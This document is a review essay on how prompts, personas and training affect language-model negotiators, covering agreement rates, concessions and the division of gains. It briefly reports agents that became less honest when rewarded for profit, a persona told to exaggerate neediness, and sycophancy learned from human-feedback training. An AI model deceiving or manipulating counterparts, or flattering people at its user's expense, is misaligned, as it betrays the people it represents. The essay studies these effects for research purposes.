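# Prompting language-model negotiators to cooperate: personas, value orientations and reasoning instructions

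## What can a prompt change in a negotiation, and how is the change measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. It can bargain when given something to sell, a price limit and a counterpart, and researchers now run thousands of these negotiations, often between two models. The model receives all its information about the negotiation as text, called the prompt. Changing the prompt may change the model's behaviour, even when the model, the item and the price limits stay the same.

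An instruction to cooperate is very easy to add to a prompt. It can affect whether the two sides reach a deal, how much each concedes to reach it, how they divide the gains and, when several agents draw on one resource, how long the resource lasts. It can improve one of these outcomes while worsening another, so whether it appears to help can depend on which outcome is measured.

When a negotiation fails, both sides can lose. If a seller would accept 40 and a buyer would pay 60, failing to agree loses them 20 of value that they could have shared. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) thought that language models might come to mediate or take part in a large fraction of interactions, many of them with no human on either side. They wanted ways to test how well such systems solve cooperation problems before anyone deploys them.

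### How the talks are set up

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) publishes its prompts in full and uses a set-up close to the simplest possible. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model since superseded, play the seller and the buyer of a single item. Each copy starts with standing instructions, which most later work places in a "system prompt" that stays in force for the whole conversation. The seller's instructions begin with its role, its goal (the highest possible price) and the lowest price it may accept, which is private. They then set rules of conduct, tell the seller to write out a strategy before every move, and list the permitted messages: offer, accept, reject, counteroffer, end the conversation. The software removes the strategy before forwarding the message. The seller moves first, and the two alternate until one accepts or ends the conversation.

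Each party has a private limit that economists call a reservation price, the worst price at which the party still prefers a deal to no deal. When the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and this range is called the bargaining zone. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a house sale in which the seller will go down to $225,000 and the buyer up to $235,000. The zone is $10,000 wide, and the asking price of $240,000, which both parties see, is above it. When the buyer's limit is below the seller's, there is no zone, and the right outcome is no deal.

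Experimental set-ups differ in ways that affect the results. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents receive a new prompt at every turn that repeats the whole dialogue and the current offer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) lets the agents write freely and uses another model, GPT-4o, to extract the latest price and judge whether the buyer has accepted, so the agreements it records depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of the text. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), both sides submit a price simultaneously, and once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, replace the opposing model with a simulator whose rules they know, so if the tested agent does badly, they can rule out an unusually stubborn opponent as the cause.

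The measured effect of a prompt also depends on the baseline. Default behaviour is what a model does when the prompt gives it a role and payoffs but no disposition, and many supposedly plain prompts contain a disposition anyway. Deng and colleagues describe their agents as strategic, aggressive, patient and completely rational. The base prompt in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* stresses that making a deal is important and that any deal above the reservation value is better than none. If the same cooperative sentence were added to both prompts, its effect would be measured against two quite different baselines.

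### Four kinds of instruction

A persona prompt gives the model a character or disposition. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, put a string of adjectives before each agent's system prompt. Their disagreeable version begins "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and lists four more. The adjectives come from the Big Five, the standard psychological scheme of five personality traits, including agreeableness. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) builds its bargaining characters from the same five traits and includes a control agent with no persona, which is the comparison needed to measure a persona's effect.

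A value orientation sets how much weight an agent should give the other side's payoff relative to its own. Psychologists measure this weight in people as social value orientation (SVO), expressed as an angle. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) show a model six choices that a real person made about dividing points, but present them as the model's own. They then add the instruction: "These choices reflect your preferences and you must act accordingly during other tasks."

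A fairness instruction sets a standard for the division. An invented example is "Offer an even split, and refuse anything clearly worse than one." Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, assign each player a greedy, fair or selfless belief and expect a fair player to aim for 50%. Fairness instructions are not clearly distinct from personas, and Yadav and colleagues use "personality" and "prosocial belief" interchangeably. In practice, they differ because one can check a fairness instruction against a number, while a persona such as "very kind" implies no specific price.

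A reasoning scaffold prescribes steps of thought before the model acts and need not mention kindness or fairness. Yadav and colleagues test one that can be paraphrased as "Before you make an offer, predict what the other side believes, wants and intends." The most familiar scaffold asks the model to think step by step, which elicits a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river and asked them to consider what would happen if everybody acted alike, a test known as universalization. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this was done by adding a sentence stating that the stock will shrink by the following month if all the agents harvest more than a given figure, the sustainable amount. The sentence supplies a useful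 fact as well as a way of thinking, so any gain could come from either.

A prompt affects a model's behaviour only while it is in use, whereas training changes the model's parameters and so affects every later conversation. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses training for models that act as buyers and sellers. Reasoning can also come from either training or a prompt. A reasoning model has been trained to produce long reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't request it, so results for such a model may not carry over to an ordinary model given a reasoning scaffold in its prompt.

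### The games behind the results

Much of the evidence comes from stylised games, where the experimenter knows every payoff exactly. "Cooperation" refers to a different act in each.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. Giving a substantial share counts as cooperative. In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse the proposer's offer, and in the classic version a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Cooperation there means a fair offer from the proposer and, more doubtfully, acceptance by the responder, since refusing an insulting offer can enforce fairness. The rules vary between studies. Chan and colleagues let the proposer keep its share after a refusal, while Yadav and colleagues allow up to five rounds of offers on how to split $10, which makes their version much closer to haggling.

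In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. A public goods game creates the same conflict in a group. Each member decides how much to contribute to a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Contributing is the cooperative act.

In the centipede game, two players take turns over a growing pot, and each can either take the larger share and end the game or cooperate by passing. In the version that Saponara and colleagues use, stopping on the first turn gives the players 30 and 10, while stopping on the sixth gives them 60 and 180, so even the smaller share on the sixth turn is more than the larger share on the first. In a common-resource game, a group harvests a stock that regrows. The members cooperate if together they take no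 more than the sustainability threshold, which is the most they can take now without leaving less for the next period.

### What the measures catch and miss

The most common measure is the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. The next most common is the concession, a move from one's previous offer towards the other side's position. Both are easy to count but can be misleading.

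Large concessions from an extreme opening offer are not a sign of generosity. In a dialogue that Deng and colleagues print, the seller's limit is 1,000 and the buyer's is 1,100. The seller opens at 2,000 and drops to 1,500, 1,200 and finally 1,100, which the buyer accepts. The seller has conceded 900 and the buyer, whose first counteroffer was 1,000, has conceded only 100. Yet the price is exactly at the buyer's limit, so the seller gets the entire gain. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) partly avoids this problem in a refund dispute by measuring every concession down from the same starting figure of 100. Shah and colleagues fit a curve to each sequence of offers, which separates the pace of the concessions from their total size and from the level around which the offers move.

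An agreement rate can be too low or too high, because agents both miss possible deals and accept bad ones. In another run with the same limits, the seller turned down 1,000 and then 1,050, and the buyer left when the price reached 1,200, so a possible deal was lost. In a third, the buyer accepted 1,200 despite its limit of 1,100, explaining that the offer was close. That run counts as an agreement, although the buyer would have been better off without it. Where no bargaining zone existed, the Gemini agents still closed a deal in roughly 5% of runs. A prompt that makes agents keener to agree could plausibly raise that figure, but an experiment with only feasible deals would not show the increase. Zhang and colleagues score the infeasible cases separately for this reason.

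A low agreement rate is also ambiguous, because an agent may refuse to bargain or may bargain normally but never accept an offer. Keluskar and colleagues therefore tracked how offers moved separately from whether they were accepted, and ran a control agent told to keep proposing and never accept. Their disagreeable agents moved their offers about as readily as the baseline agents did, but rarely accepted one.

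An agent's expected gain is its agreement rate multiplied by its average gain per deal, counting no deal as zero. The average gain can vary a lot while the agreement rate barely changes. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests of 13 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the feasible deals and captured 52% of the bargaining zone per deal, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 70%. These differences are between models rather than prompts, but the same calculation applies to prompts.

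Deng and colleagues measure the split by dividing the price's distance from the middle of the zone by the zone's width. This bias runs from −0.5, where the buyer gets everything, to +0.5, where the seller does. They then prompted both agents to be busy and to want a quick deal, even at a slightly worse price. Each agent also knew the other's limit. Among the wider zones, the average bias rose from 0.13 with patient agents to 0.28 with busy ones, so the seller's share of the gain rose from 63% to 78%, even though both agents had the same disposition.

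Bargaining theory predicts this. If a gain keeps a fraction δ of its value after each round of delay, and δ is the same for both sides, the party that moves first should get 1/(1+δ) of the gain. That share grows as the two become less patient. However, the busy agents' prompt also lacks the passage instructing an agent to keep negotiating after it receives an acceptable offer, so the one added sentence may not explain the whole difference.

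Games with a shared resource need even more measures. Piatti and colleagues report survival time (the number of periods before the resource collapses), total harvest, efficiency, equality and overuse because, they argue, no single number can describe such a game. In their results, groups of Llama-3-70B agents and groups of GPT-4o agents had similar equality scores, 91 and 94 out of 100, but the resource lasted one month for the Llama groups and an average of 9.3 months, out of a possible 12, for the GPT-4o groups.

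An invented example shows how the price measures compare. A seller has a reservation price of 40 and a buyer has one of 60. With prompt A, the seller's agent always gets a deal, at 42. With prompt B, it holds out for 55 and gets a deal 65% of the time.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 65% |
| Price when a deal happens | 42 | 55 |
| Seller's expected gain | 2 | 0.65 × 15 = 9.75 |
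| Buyer's expected gain | 18 | 0.65 × 5 = 3.25 |
| Joint expected gain | 20 | 13 |

Compared with prompt B, prompt A raises the agreement rate and the joint gain but cuts the seller's own expected gain by about four fifths. Anyone who reads only the first two measures will recommend A, but the seller should prefer B as long as it leads to a deal in more than 2 of 15 negotiations, or about 13%.

That trade-off isn't necessary. A prompt that always closed at 50 would give each side 10, which is better than prompt B for the seller, the buyer and the two combined. Prompt A hurts the seller because the price is 42, and the agreement rate would be 100% at either price.

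## How do language-model negotiators behave when nobody tells them to cooperate?

Without a prompt to cooperate, language models negotiate differently across experiments. Some experiments support researchers' common suspicion that the models are too agreeable, conceding early and accepting too much. In others, models hold out for an extreme price or fail to reach deals that would have benefited everyone.

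### Concessions in a trading game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a three-player game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody, but each player has a private value, between $0.10 and $1.00, for each of the other colours. The players take turns proposing swaps, three each, and the other two accept or decline. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, moving it from the first to the second creates $0.70 for them to share.

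The researchers recruited 216 people, then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of "Bayesian" agents. Both language models date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them. The Bayesian agent is a program written for this one game. It rules out private values that don't fit the other players' decisions, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It would therefore choose a trade worth $4 with a 50% chance of acceptance over one worth $1 with a 90% chance.

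These are the results with three colours of chip. The first row compares each group's total gain with the largest total possible if no player ends up worse off than at the start.

| | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest possible gain | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | $1.21 | $0.44 | $0.33 | $3.17 |
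| Chips offered per chip requested, in accepted trades | 1.04 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o groups did about as well as human groups, but their proposers gained only roughly a third as much from each accepted trade, even though the prompt told the model to "make as much money as possible" and never to propose a trade at a loss. This low gain is stronger evidence of concession than the chip counts, because a proposer can offer more chips than it requests and still profit. For example, a proposer who trades eight chips it values at $0.50 each for five it values at $0.90 each ends up $0.50 better off.

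The concessions barely show in the group totals because every player proposes on some turns and responds on others. A GPT-4o agent gives value away when it proposes and gets some back when another GPT-4o agent does. It would get much less back from a Bayesian agent, but this is a prediction, because Qian and colleagues never mixed player types within a group. Even within the groups they tested, agents that conceded early gave up chips they later needed for better trades.

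Some of this behaviour may result from arithmetic errors. The game's interface showed human proposers what their chips would be worth after a trade, but the printed prompt left the model to work this out. In the two-colour game, Gemini's accepted proposals cost the proposer an average of $0.31, against explicit instructions. Either generosity or miscalculation could produce that result. A refined version that generated several proposals and then chose among them did little better.

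Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, behaved differently, with about 90% of their offers trading one chip for one chip. These offers gained the proposer almost nothing and rarely caused it a loss. This looks more like a rule of thumb than a tendency to please.

### Stubborn and compliant in the same house sale

Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models negotiate the house sale described earlier, in which any price from $225,000 to $235,000 benefits both sides. Each model played both roles in 100 negotiations, and the comparison came from existing records of human negotiators. To describe the offers, they fitted the curve

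y = d + b · tanh(ax − c),

where y is the offer on turn x. The curve is S-shaped: offers start nearly flat, move quickly and flatten again. The anchor, d, is the level around which they move, b is half the total movement, a sets the pace, and c sets the timing. The fast stretch lasts about 1.32/|a| turns, so in a negotiation of T turns they define rigidity as

1 − 1.32/(|a|T).

Rigidity is 0.8 if all the fast movement takes 2 turns out of 10, and close to 0 if the movement is spread over the whole negotiation.

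| | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 |

The GPT-4.1-mini buyer seems to have conceded little, although Shah and colleagues interpret its score of 0.008 as a sign of over-compliance. Its offers centred on $225,000, the best price it could get, and it typically paid that amount. Its curve was also the flattest in the comparison. The GPT-4o-mini seller scored slightly above human sellers for rigidity but still sold at the lowest price it could accept. The index describes when concessions happen, so a seller can score as rigid and still give away the entire gain in a quick burst of concessions.

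When GPT-4o-mini negotiated with itself, the agreed price typically gave the buyer the whole gain from the deal. The same model gave way as the seller and held firm as the buyer, which is hard to explain by a general wish to agree. The instructions may explain part of this difference. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print come from later runs with unequal bargaining power. They give $225,000 as the buyer's target, so a buyer that sticks to this figure may simply be following instructions.

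Those later runs varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. When the prompt included details of the house and neighbouring sales, GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000 in all six scenarios, even when the seller was in the stronger position. GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000, even when the buyer was in the stronger position. GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 without the details and between $230,000 and $233,800 with them, which moved at least half of the gain from the buyer to the seller.

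Sellers were also more accommodating than buyers in the multi-issue bargaining in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Agents correctly identified what their counterparts valued but often made concessions without getting anything they valued in return, and the final deals followed the opening offers. Sellers don't always give in, however. In Deng and colleagues' simpler sale, Gemini sellers took most of the gain.

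### Why some agents fail to agree at all

Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, report nearly the opposite of over-acceptance. In their role-plays, success rates without an explicit instruction to cooperate were 50–80% lower than with one, and 50–60% lower than past studies had found for humans. They published the work as a one-page abstract and don't name the models, describe the game, define success or specify whether "50–80% lower" is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. If 90% of the instructed negotiations succeeded, the uninstructed rate would be very low either way, at 18–45% if the figure is a proportion or 10–40% if it is in percentage points.

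The task could explain much of this. Each party in these role-plays had a BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", which is whatever it gets by walking away. A deal has to leave each party better off than its BATNA would, so an agent with a good BATNA is right to refuse a poor offer.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) shows how demanding such a role-play can be. It adapts a classroom exercise in which several parties negotiate several issues at once. Each party has secret scores for the possible outcomes and a minimum total that it must reach. An invented version with three issues and three options for each would have 27 possible packages, perhaps only two of which satisfy everybody. Being accommodating isn't enough to find one of those two, because an agent that gives way on the wrong issue falls below its own minimum and has to refuse the package.

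Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested both an easy and a hard task. In the easy one, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the reverse values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields 400 points combined, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300. The researchers told the agents only to find a division that both found acceptable. Llama 3.1 8B agreed in 90% of runs and Llama 4 Scout in 93%. Two of Llama 3.1 8B's three apparent failures turned out, when the researchers read them, to be agreements that their software had missed. But the agreed deals averaged only 75% and 76% of the possible points, about what even splits would produce.

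The hard task required three agents to agree on exactly the same assignment of five jobs within six rounds. One run in 24 succeeded. A strict message format may have caused some of the failures, but Albayaydh and Zhao didn't keep the transcripts that would show how many. Even so, success fell from over 90% to about 4% when the task changed, a bigger drop than the one Jiang and Akçakır attribute to the missing instruction.

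The instruction to cooperate still made a large difference in the task where it was tested. It is unclear why, because telling agents to cooperate may also tell them that the goal is a joint agreement. Jiang and Akçakır found that giving agents an agreeable personality had only a marginal effect. If the uninstructed agents had failed because they weren't agreeable enough, that personality should have helped more.

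### Does training on human approval cause early concession?

The usual explanation for over-acceptance is the way developers train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree when it shouldn't, which researchers call sycophancy. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that this tendency carries over to bargaining, where agreeing to the opponent's price is the pleasant reply, so the model concedes before it needs to.

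RLHF can explain these concessions only if the model treats its opponent as the person to please. RLHF rewards a model for pleasing its user, and a user who sends an agent to negotiate wants a good price. The model might treat its opponent as the user, because the code that Albayaydh and Zhao print labels the opponent's messages as the user's. An experimenter could test this by labelling the same messages as a third party's and checking whether concessions shrink.

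Albayaydh and Zhao say that their experiments don't test the explanation. Qian and colleagues also offer it as a conjecture, along with two others. Models may play safe because they get no feedback on their results, or they may have learned to avoid unequal outcomes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the existing evidence for the explanation's first step, that RLHF leads to sycophancy, as mostly observational and unable to separate the possible causes.

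A direct test would put the same model through the same negotiation before and after RLHF. The material for such a test already exists. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) pairs more than a hundred base models with versions trained further to be useful assistants, and its tasks include bargaining. This further training usually combines several methods, so a study of RLHF would also have to isolate that stage.

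*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) comes closest to an experiment on the cause. One agent holds a sum of money and another tries to talk it into handing some over. After Qwen3-8B was trained on 8,000 persuasive dialogues that contained no refusals, it gave away 83.5% of its money as the holder, up from 12.4% before training. By the second turn it had conceded $49.71 on average, up from $3.50.

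This shows that training can quickly teach a model to concede early. But the model was imitating dialogues in which nobody refused, which is different from being rewarded for answers that people like. I give more weight to the 12.4% figure. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, had already been trained as an assistant and still kept nearly nine tenths of its money, so that earlier training didn't make it concede easily in this game.

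Other researchers have used training to reduce concessions. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model often conceded too much after meeting resistance. After training that rewarded good outcomes, it kept the items it valued most and conceded on those it valued less. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, rewarding agents for their own profit made them tougher and less honest. Neither result shows why the models conceded in the first place, because the same training would also improve a model that was merely bad at bargaining.

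Lack of skill is a serious alternative explanation for why agents accept bad deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents on supply contracts and found that more capable models created more value and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. If training on approval were the main reason agents accept bad deals, we wouldn't expect greater capability alone to prevent it.

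### Are current models too agreeable?

Recent models still reach a deal in almost every negotiation they complete. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 of them run a simulated online business and haggle with suppliers. Of 12,060 completed sessions classed as honest, 73 ended without a deal. These figures exclude the 10.9% of sessions that a model opened and never returned to, so the true rate of agreement is lower, though still high.

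These agents bargained before agreeing. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811. No model got prices down to the supplier's cost floor. Scores varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier behaviour.

Even top models have room to improve as negotiators. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on economic rewards captured more than twice as much of the available gain as GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. This shows that GPT-5.4 bargains less well than a specialist, but not that it is too agreeable. *PieArena* (2026) found that frontier agents negotiate about as well as MBA students.

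Language models in general do seem to have a strong tendency to close two-party deals when a deal is available. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review, also describes a supply-chain study in which models reached deals more often than humans did. Only particular models in particular roles give away too much, such as GPT-4o when proposing trades or GPT-4o-mini when selling a house. The description "too agreeable" fits even less well when agents share a resource. Piatti and colleagues found that groups of Llama-3-70B agents exhausted theirs within a month.

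A cooperative prompt therefore can't raise the agreement rate much in an ordinary two-party sale, where it is more likely to change the price. It could raise the rate far more in role-plays with several parties and good outside alternatives, where agents without such a prompt often fail to reach a deal.

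## Do cooperative and competitive personas change agreement rates and concessions?

A persona prompt describes a negotiator, and the model infers how that negotiator would bargain. The prompt can change the tone of the agent's messages, the offers it makes and its final decision to accept or refuse, but these don't have to change together. For example, an agent can haggle rudely and still accept a fair price.

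Disagreeable personas can prevent nearly all deals between two agents, and agreeable ones can greatly raise the agreement rate when it starts low. It is less clear which part of the agent's behaviour produces these results.

### How researchers write a persona

The simplest persona is a label or a short character sketch. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* uses six characters (cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish, cunning and desperate) and describes each in three prompts, so that the agent doesn't depend on any single instruction. Sketches like these can easily end up prescribing tactics. One describes "a calculated performer who exaggerates neediness to gain concessions" and includes an instruction to beg and plead.

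Most other experiments use the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods). Agreeableness ranges from antagonism to cooperation, so it is the closest of the five to what bargaining researchers mean by a cooperative negotiator. *Personality engineering with AI agents* cites a finding by Barry and Friedman that agreeableness puts people at a disadvantage when they divide a fixed sum, but not when they have several issues to trade.

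In 1992 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published pairs of adjectives for the two ends of each trait, such as unkind–kind and harsh–lenient. Researchers set a trait high or low by choosing one end of each pair and adding a qualifier. Keluskar and colleagues use seven pairs for each trait and nine levels of intensity. Most of their results come from the second-lowest and second-highest levels, where the qualifier is "very".

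Some personas set only one of the five personality traits. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, an agreeable agent is "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic" and a disagreeable one is "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile". Other personas set all five. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent 15 adjectives, three for each trait, and *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) draws a random level for every trait. A full profile is more like a person, but the experimenter needs many more runs to separate the effect of agreeableness from those of the other four traits.

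Researchers can also describe a persona without adjectives. *The Power of Personality* (2025) uses statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "Feel others' emotions" for an agreeable agent and "Insult people" for a disagreeable one. *Personality engineering with AI agents* proposes numbers, such as 50 out of 100 for both warmth and dominance. Because the two scales are separate, a researcher can ask for an agent that is both very warm and very dominant, a combination that many negotiation theorists recommend but few people can sustain. The numbers aren't calibrated, though, so going from 60 to 70 may change behaviour by a different amount than going from 70 to 80.

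The personas in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) are mostly bargaining rules. Each simulated haulage firm gets an exact opening rate, a floor, a maximum concession per round and conditions for walking away, along with a description of its style. These firms are useful opponents for testing a negotiator, but they can't show how personality affects concessions, because the prompt already fixes most of those concessions.

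### Haggling between agents with the same personality

Keluskar and colleagues published the most detailed of these experiments in June 2026. It used 50 bargaining tasks from MultiAgentBench, a public collection of tasks for groups of agents. In each task, a buyer and a seller haggle over a consumer product, such as a replacement remote control for an air conditioner. The agents use three commands to propose a price, accept an offer or end the negotiation.

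The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, with 100 runs per condition for the first three. Newer models have since replaced all four. Both agents in a run had the same persona, so the experiment can't show whether a disagreeable agent would exploit an agreeable one. A fourth condition described a disagreeable person in more polite words. These are the shares of runs that ended in a deal.

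| | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Disagreeable, politer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

Grok-3 reached no deals in any condition, so its agreement rate can't show an effect. Claude's rate without a persona is listed as 31% in one table and 40% in another table of the same paper. If 40% is right, its gain from the agreeable persona would be smaller but still large.

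The disagreeable persona had the same effect on all three models. The agreeable persona nearly doubled the agreement rate for GPT-4o and Claude, but DeepSeek's rise from 18% to 26% could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (12–27% and 18–35%).

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that personality prompts mainly make models adversarial and do little to make them more cooperative. They suggest that training has already made these models about as agreeable as a prompt can make them. Their bargaining results don't fit this conclusion well, because the agreeable persona raised GPT-4o's agreement rate by 34 percentage points, almost as much as the disagreeable persona lowered it (36 points). For Claude, the increase was 29 points and the decrease was 31. The conclusion fits their coding results better, since the agreeable persona changed very little there.

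A cooperative prompt can therefore raise the agreement rate a lot even in a two-party sale, if agents without the prompt usually fail to agree, as they did here. The average negotiation lasted only two or three rounds, which may partly explain those failures. Keluskar and colleagues report neither the agreed prices nor the agents' limits, so some of the extra deals may have been bad for the buyer or the seller.

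### Agents that keep bargaining and never accept

Keluskar and colleagues compared their disagreeable agents with the control agent instructed to keep proposing and never accept, to distinguish refusing to bargain from refusing to accept. These are the shares of runs in which an agent changed its opening offer.

| | No persona | Disagreeable | Never-accept control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 63% |
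| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 47% | 87% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 56% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not reported | 36% | 0% |

Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs, almost as often as agents with no persona, but accepted in only 1%. Their negotiations lasted 3.3 rounds on average, against 3.2 without a persona, so they didn't give up early.

The control agents, which were ordered never to agree, test whether the disagreeable adjectives work as a simple order to refuse. If the adjectives did, the last two columns should be about the same, but the columns differ for every model. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents revised their offers more often than the control agents, while disagreeable DeepSeek and Grok agents revised theirs less often. For DeepSeek and Grok, the persona therefore affected the offers themselves and not only the agreement rate.

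The control is a weak comparison for Claude. Claude was instructed to keep proposing but ended the negotiation on the first turn, so the control's 0% partly reflects a failure to follow the instruction. The 36% for disagreeable Claude agents is also hard to interpret without a figure for Claude agents with no persona.

Keluskar and colleagues take GPT-4o's result as a sign that agreeableness affects the final decision to accept. That may be right, but their measure of movement records only whether an agent changed its offer. A seller that drops from $50 to $49 counts the same as one that drops from $50 to $30. If two disagreeable agents each moved by a dollar or so, their offers would stay far apart, and they could end without a deal even if they were no more reluctant than usual to accept. The result shows that disagreeable GPT-4o agents were still willing to revise their offers, but not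 that they conceded as much as usual.

An experimenter could settle this by scripting one side, so that an agreeable agent and a disagreeable agent receive the same sequence of offers. Any difference in how soon they accepted would then come from the decision to accept.

### How far agreeable agents move

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* measures the size of concessions in a dispute where a buyer wants a refund and a seller wants the buyer to remove a bad review. Of the two agents, only the buyer has a persona. A buyer that asks for 70% of its money back has conceded 30%.

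Buyers with high agreeableness had conceded over 40% by the final turns. Buyers with low agreeableness or high neuroticism stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. The openness and extraversion personas ended at around 20–25%.

The agreement rate was 20% for agreeable buyers and 0% for disagreeable ones. So most agreeable buyers gave up a large part of the refund and still didn't get a deal. The two sides also had to agree on the review and an apology, and accepting a smaller refund may not have been enough to resolve those issues.

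Those two rates are weak evidence. The paper doesn't name the model or state the number of runs, but every agreement rate in it is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten runs per condition. If so, 20% means two deals. If two deals were randomly distributed across two groups of ten runs, both would fall in the same group 47% of the time. The gap in concessions is more convincing because it is large and grows over the conversation, though it probably comes from the same few runs.

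The same personas then took part in a more cooperative task. Two agents started with opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on the order in which to rescue them from a burning museum. An agent's concession score was the total number of places it moved the artworks from its original ranking, so an agent that fully adopted its partner's ranking would score 12. Agents with high agreeableness scored about 6 or 7, a little over halfway to their partner's ranking, while those with low agreeableness scored below 3.

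Agreement was 90% for agreeable agents and 70% for disagreeable ones. Three other traits made a bigger difference in this task. Openness raised agreement from 50% to 90%, extraversion from 40% to 80%, and neuroticism from 30% to 90%. The neuroticism result is odd, because highly neurotic buyers had been among the most rigid in the refund dispute. Agreeableness may be the most important trait for haggling but not for every joint decision.

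Kwon and colleagues ran a similar refund dispute on a larger scale, with 500 conversations between GPT-4o mini agents and 250 each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. More agreeable agents scored lower in all three models, by 2.5 to 4.5 points out of 100 for each unit of agreeableness. In 248 comparison conversations between people, no personality trait predicted the score. Persona prompts may therefore exaggerate how much personality affects the score.

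The set-up may explain part of the drop in score. Kwon and colleagues also used an agent's agreeableness to set how many points an apology was worth to it, so agreeable agents had different goals as well as different manners. They also prompted every agent to offer a compromise whenever it rejected a proposal, which would narrow the gap between agreeable and disagreeable agents.

Kwon and colleagues found no overall effect of agreeableness on whether an agent accepted an offer. This appears to conflict with Keluskar and colleagues, probably because the two studies measure different things. In Kwon and colleagues' analysis, the average agent has exactly a one in two chance of accepting, and a trait has equal and opposite effects depending on whether the agent or its partner has it. This pattern appears when every conversation in the sample ends with one party accepting the other's final offer.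 If that is the case here, the analysis shows which party accepted, but not whether agreeable pairs reach more deals.

### Does a hostile tone prevent agreement?

The effect on tone is the easiest to show. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, a word-counting program scored the agreeable agents at 10.3 for positive emotion in the refund dispute and the disagreeable ones at 4.6. Each group scored the same in casual small talk as in the dispute, but the persona's effect on agreement depended on the task.

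Keluskar and colleagues found something similar in teams of agents writing software. The disagreeable persona made Claude agents call each other incompetent, but they completed about as many stages of the work as before. Only Grok-3 teams completed significantly fewer.

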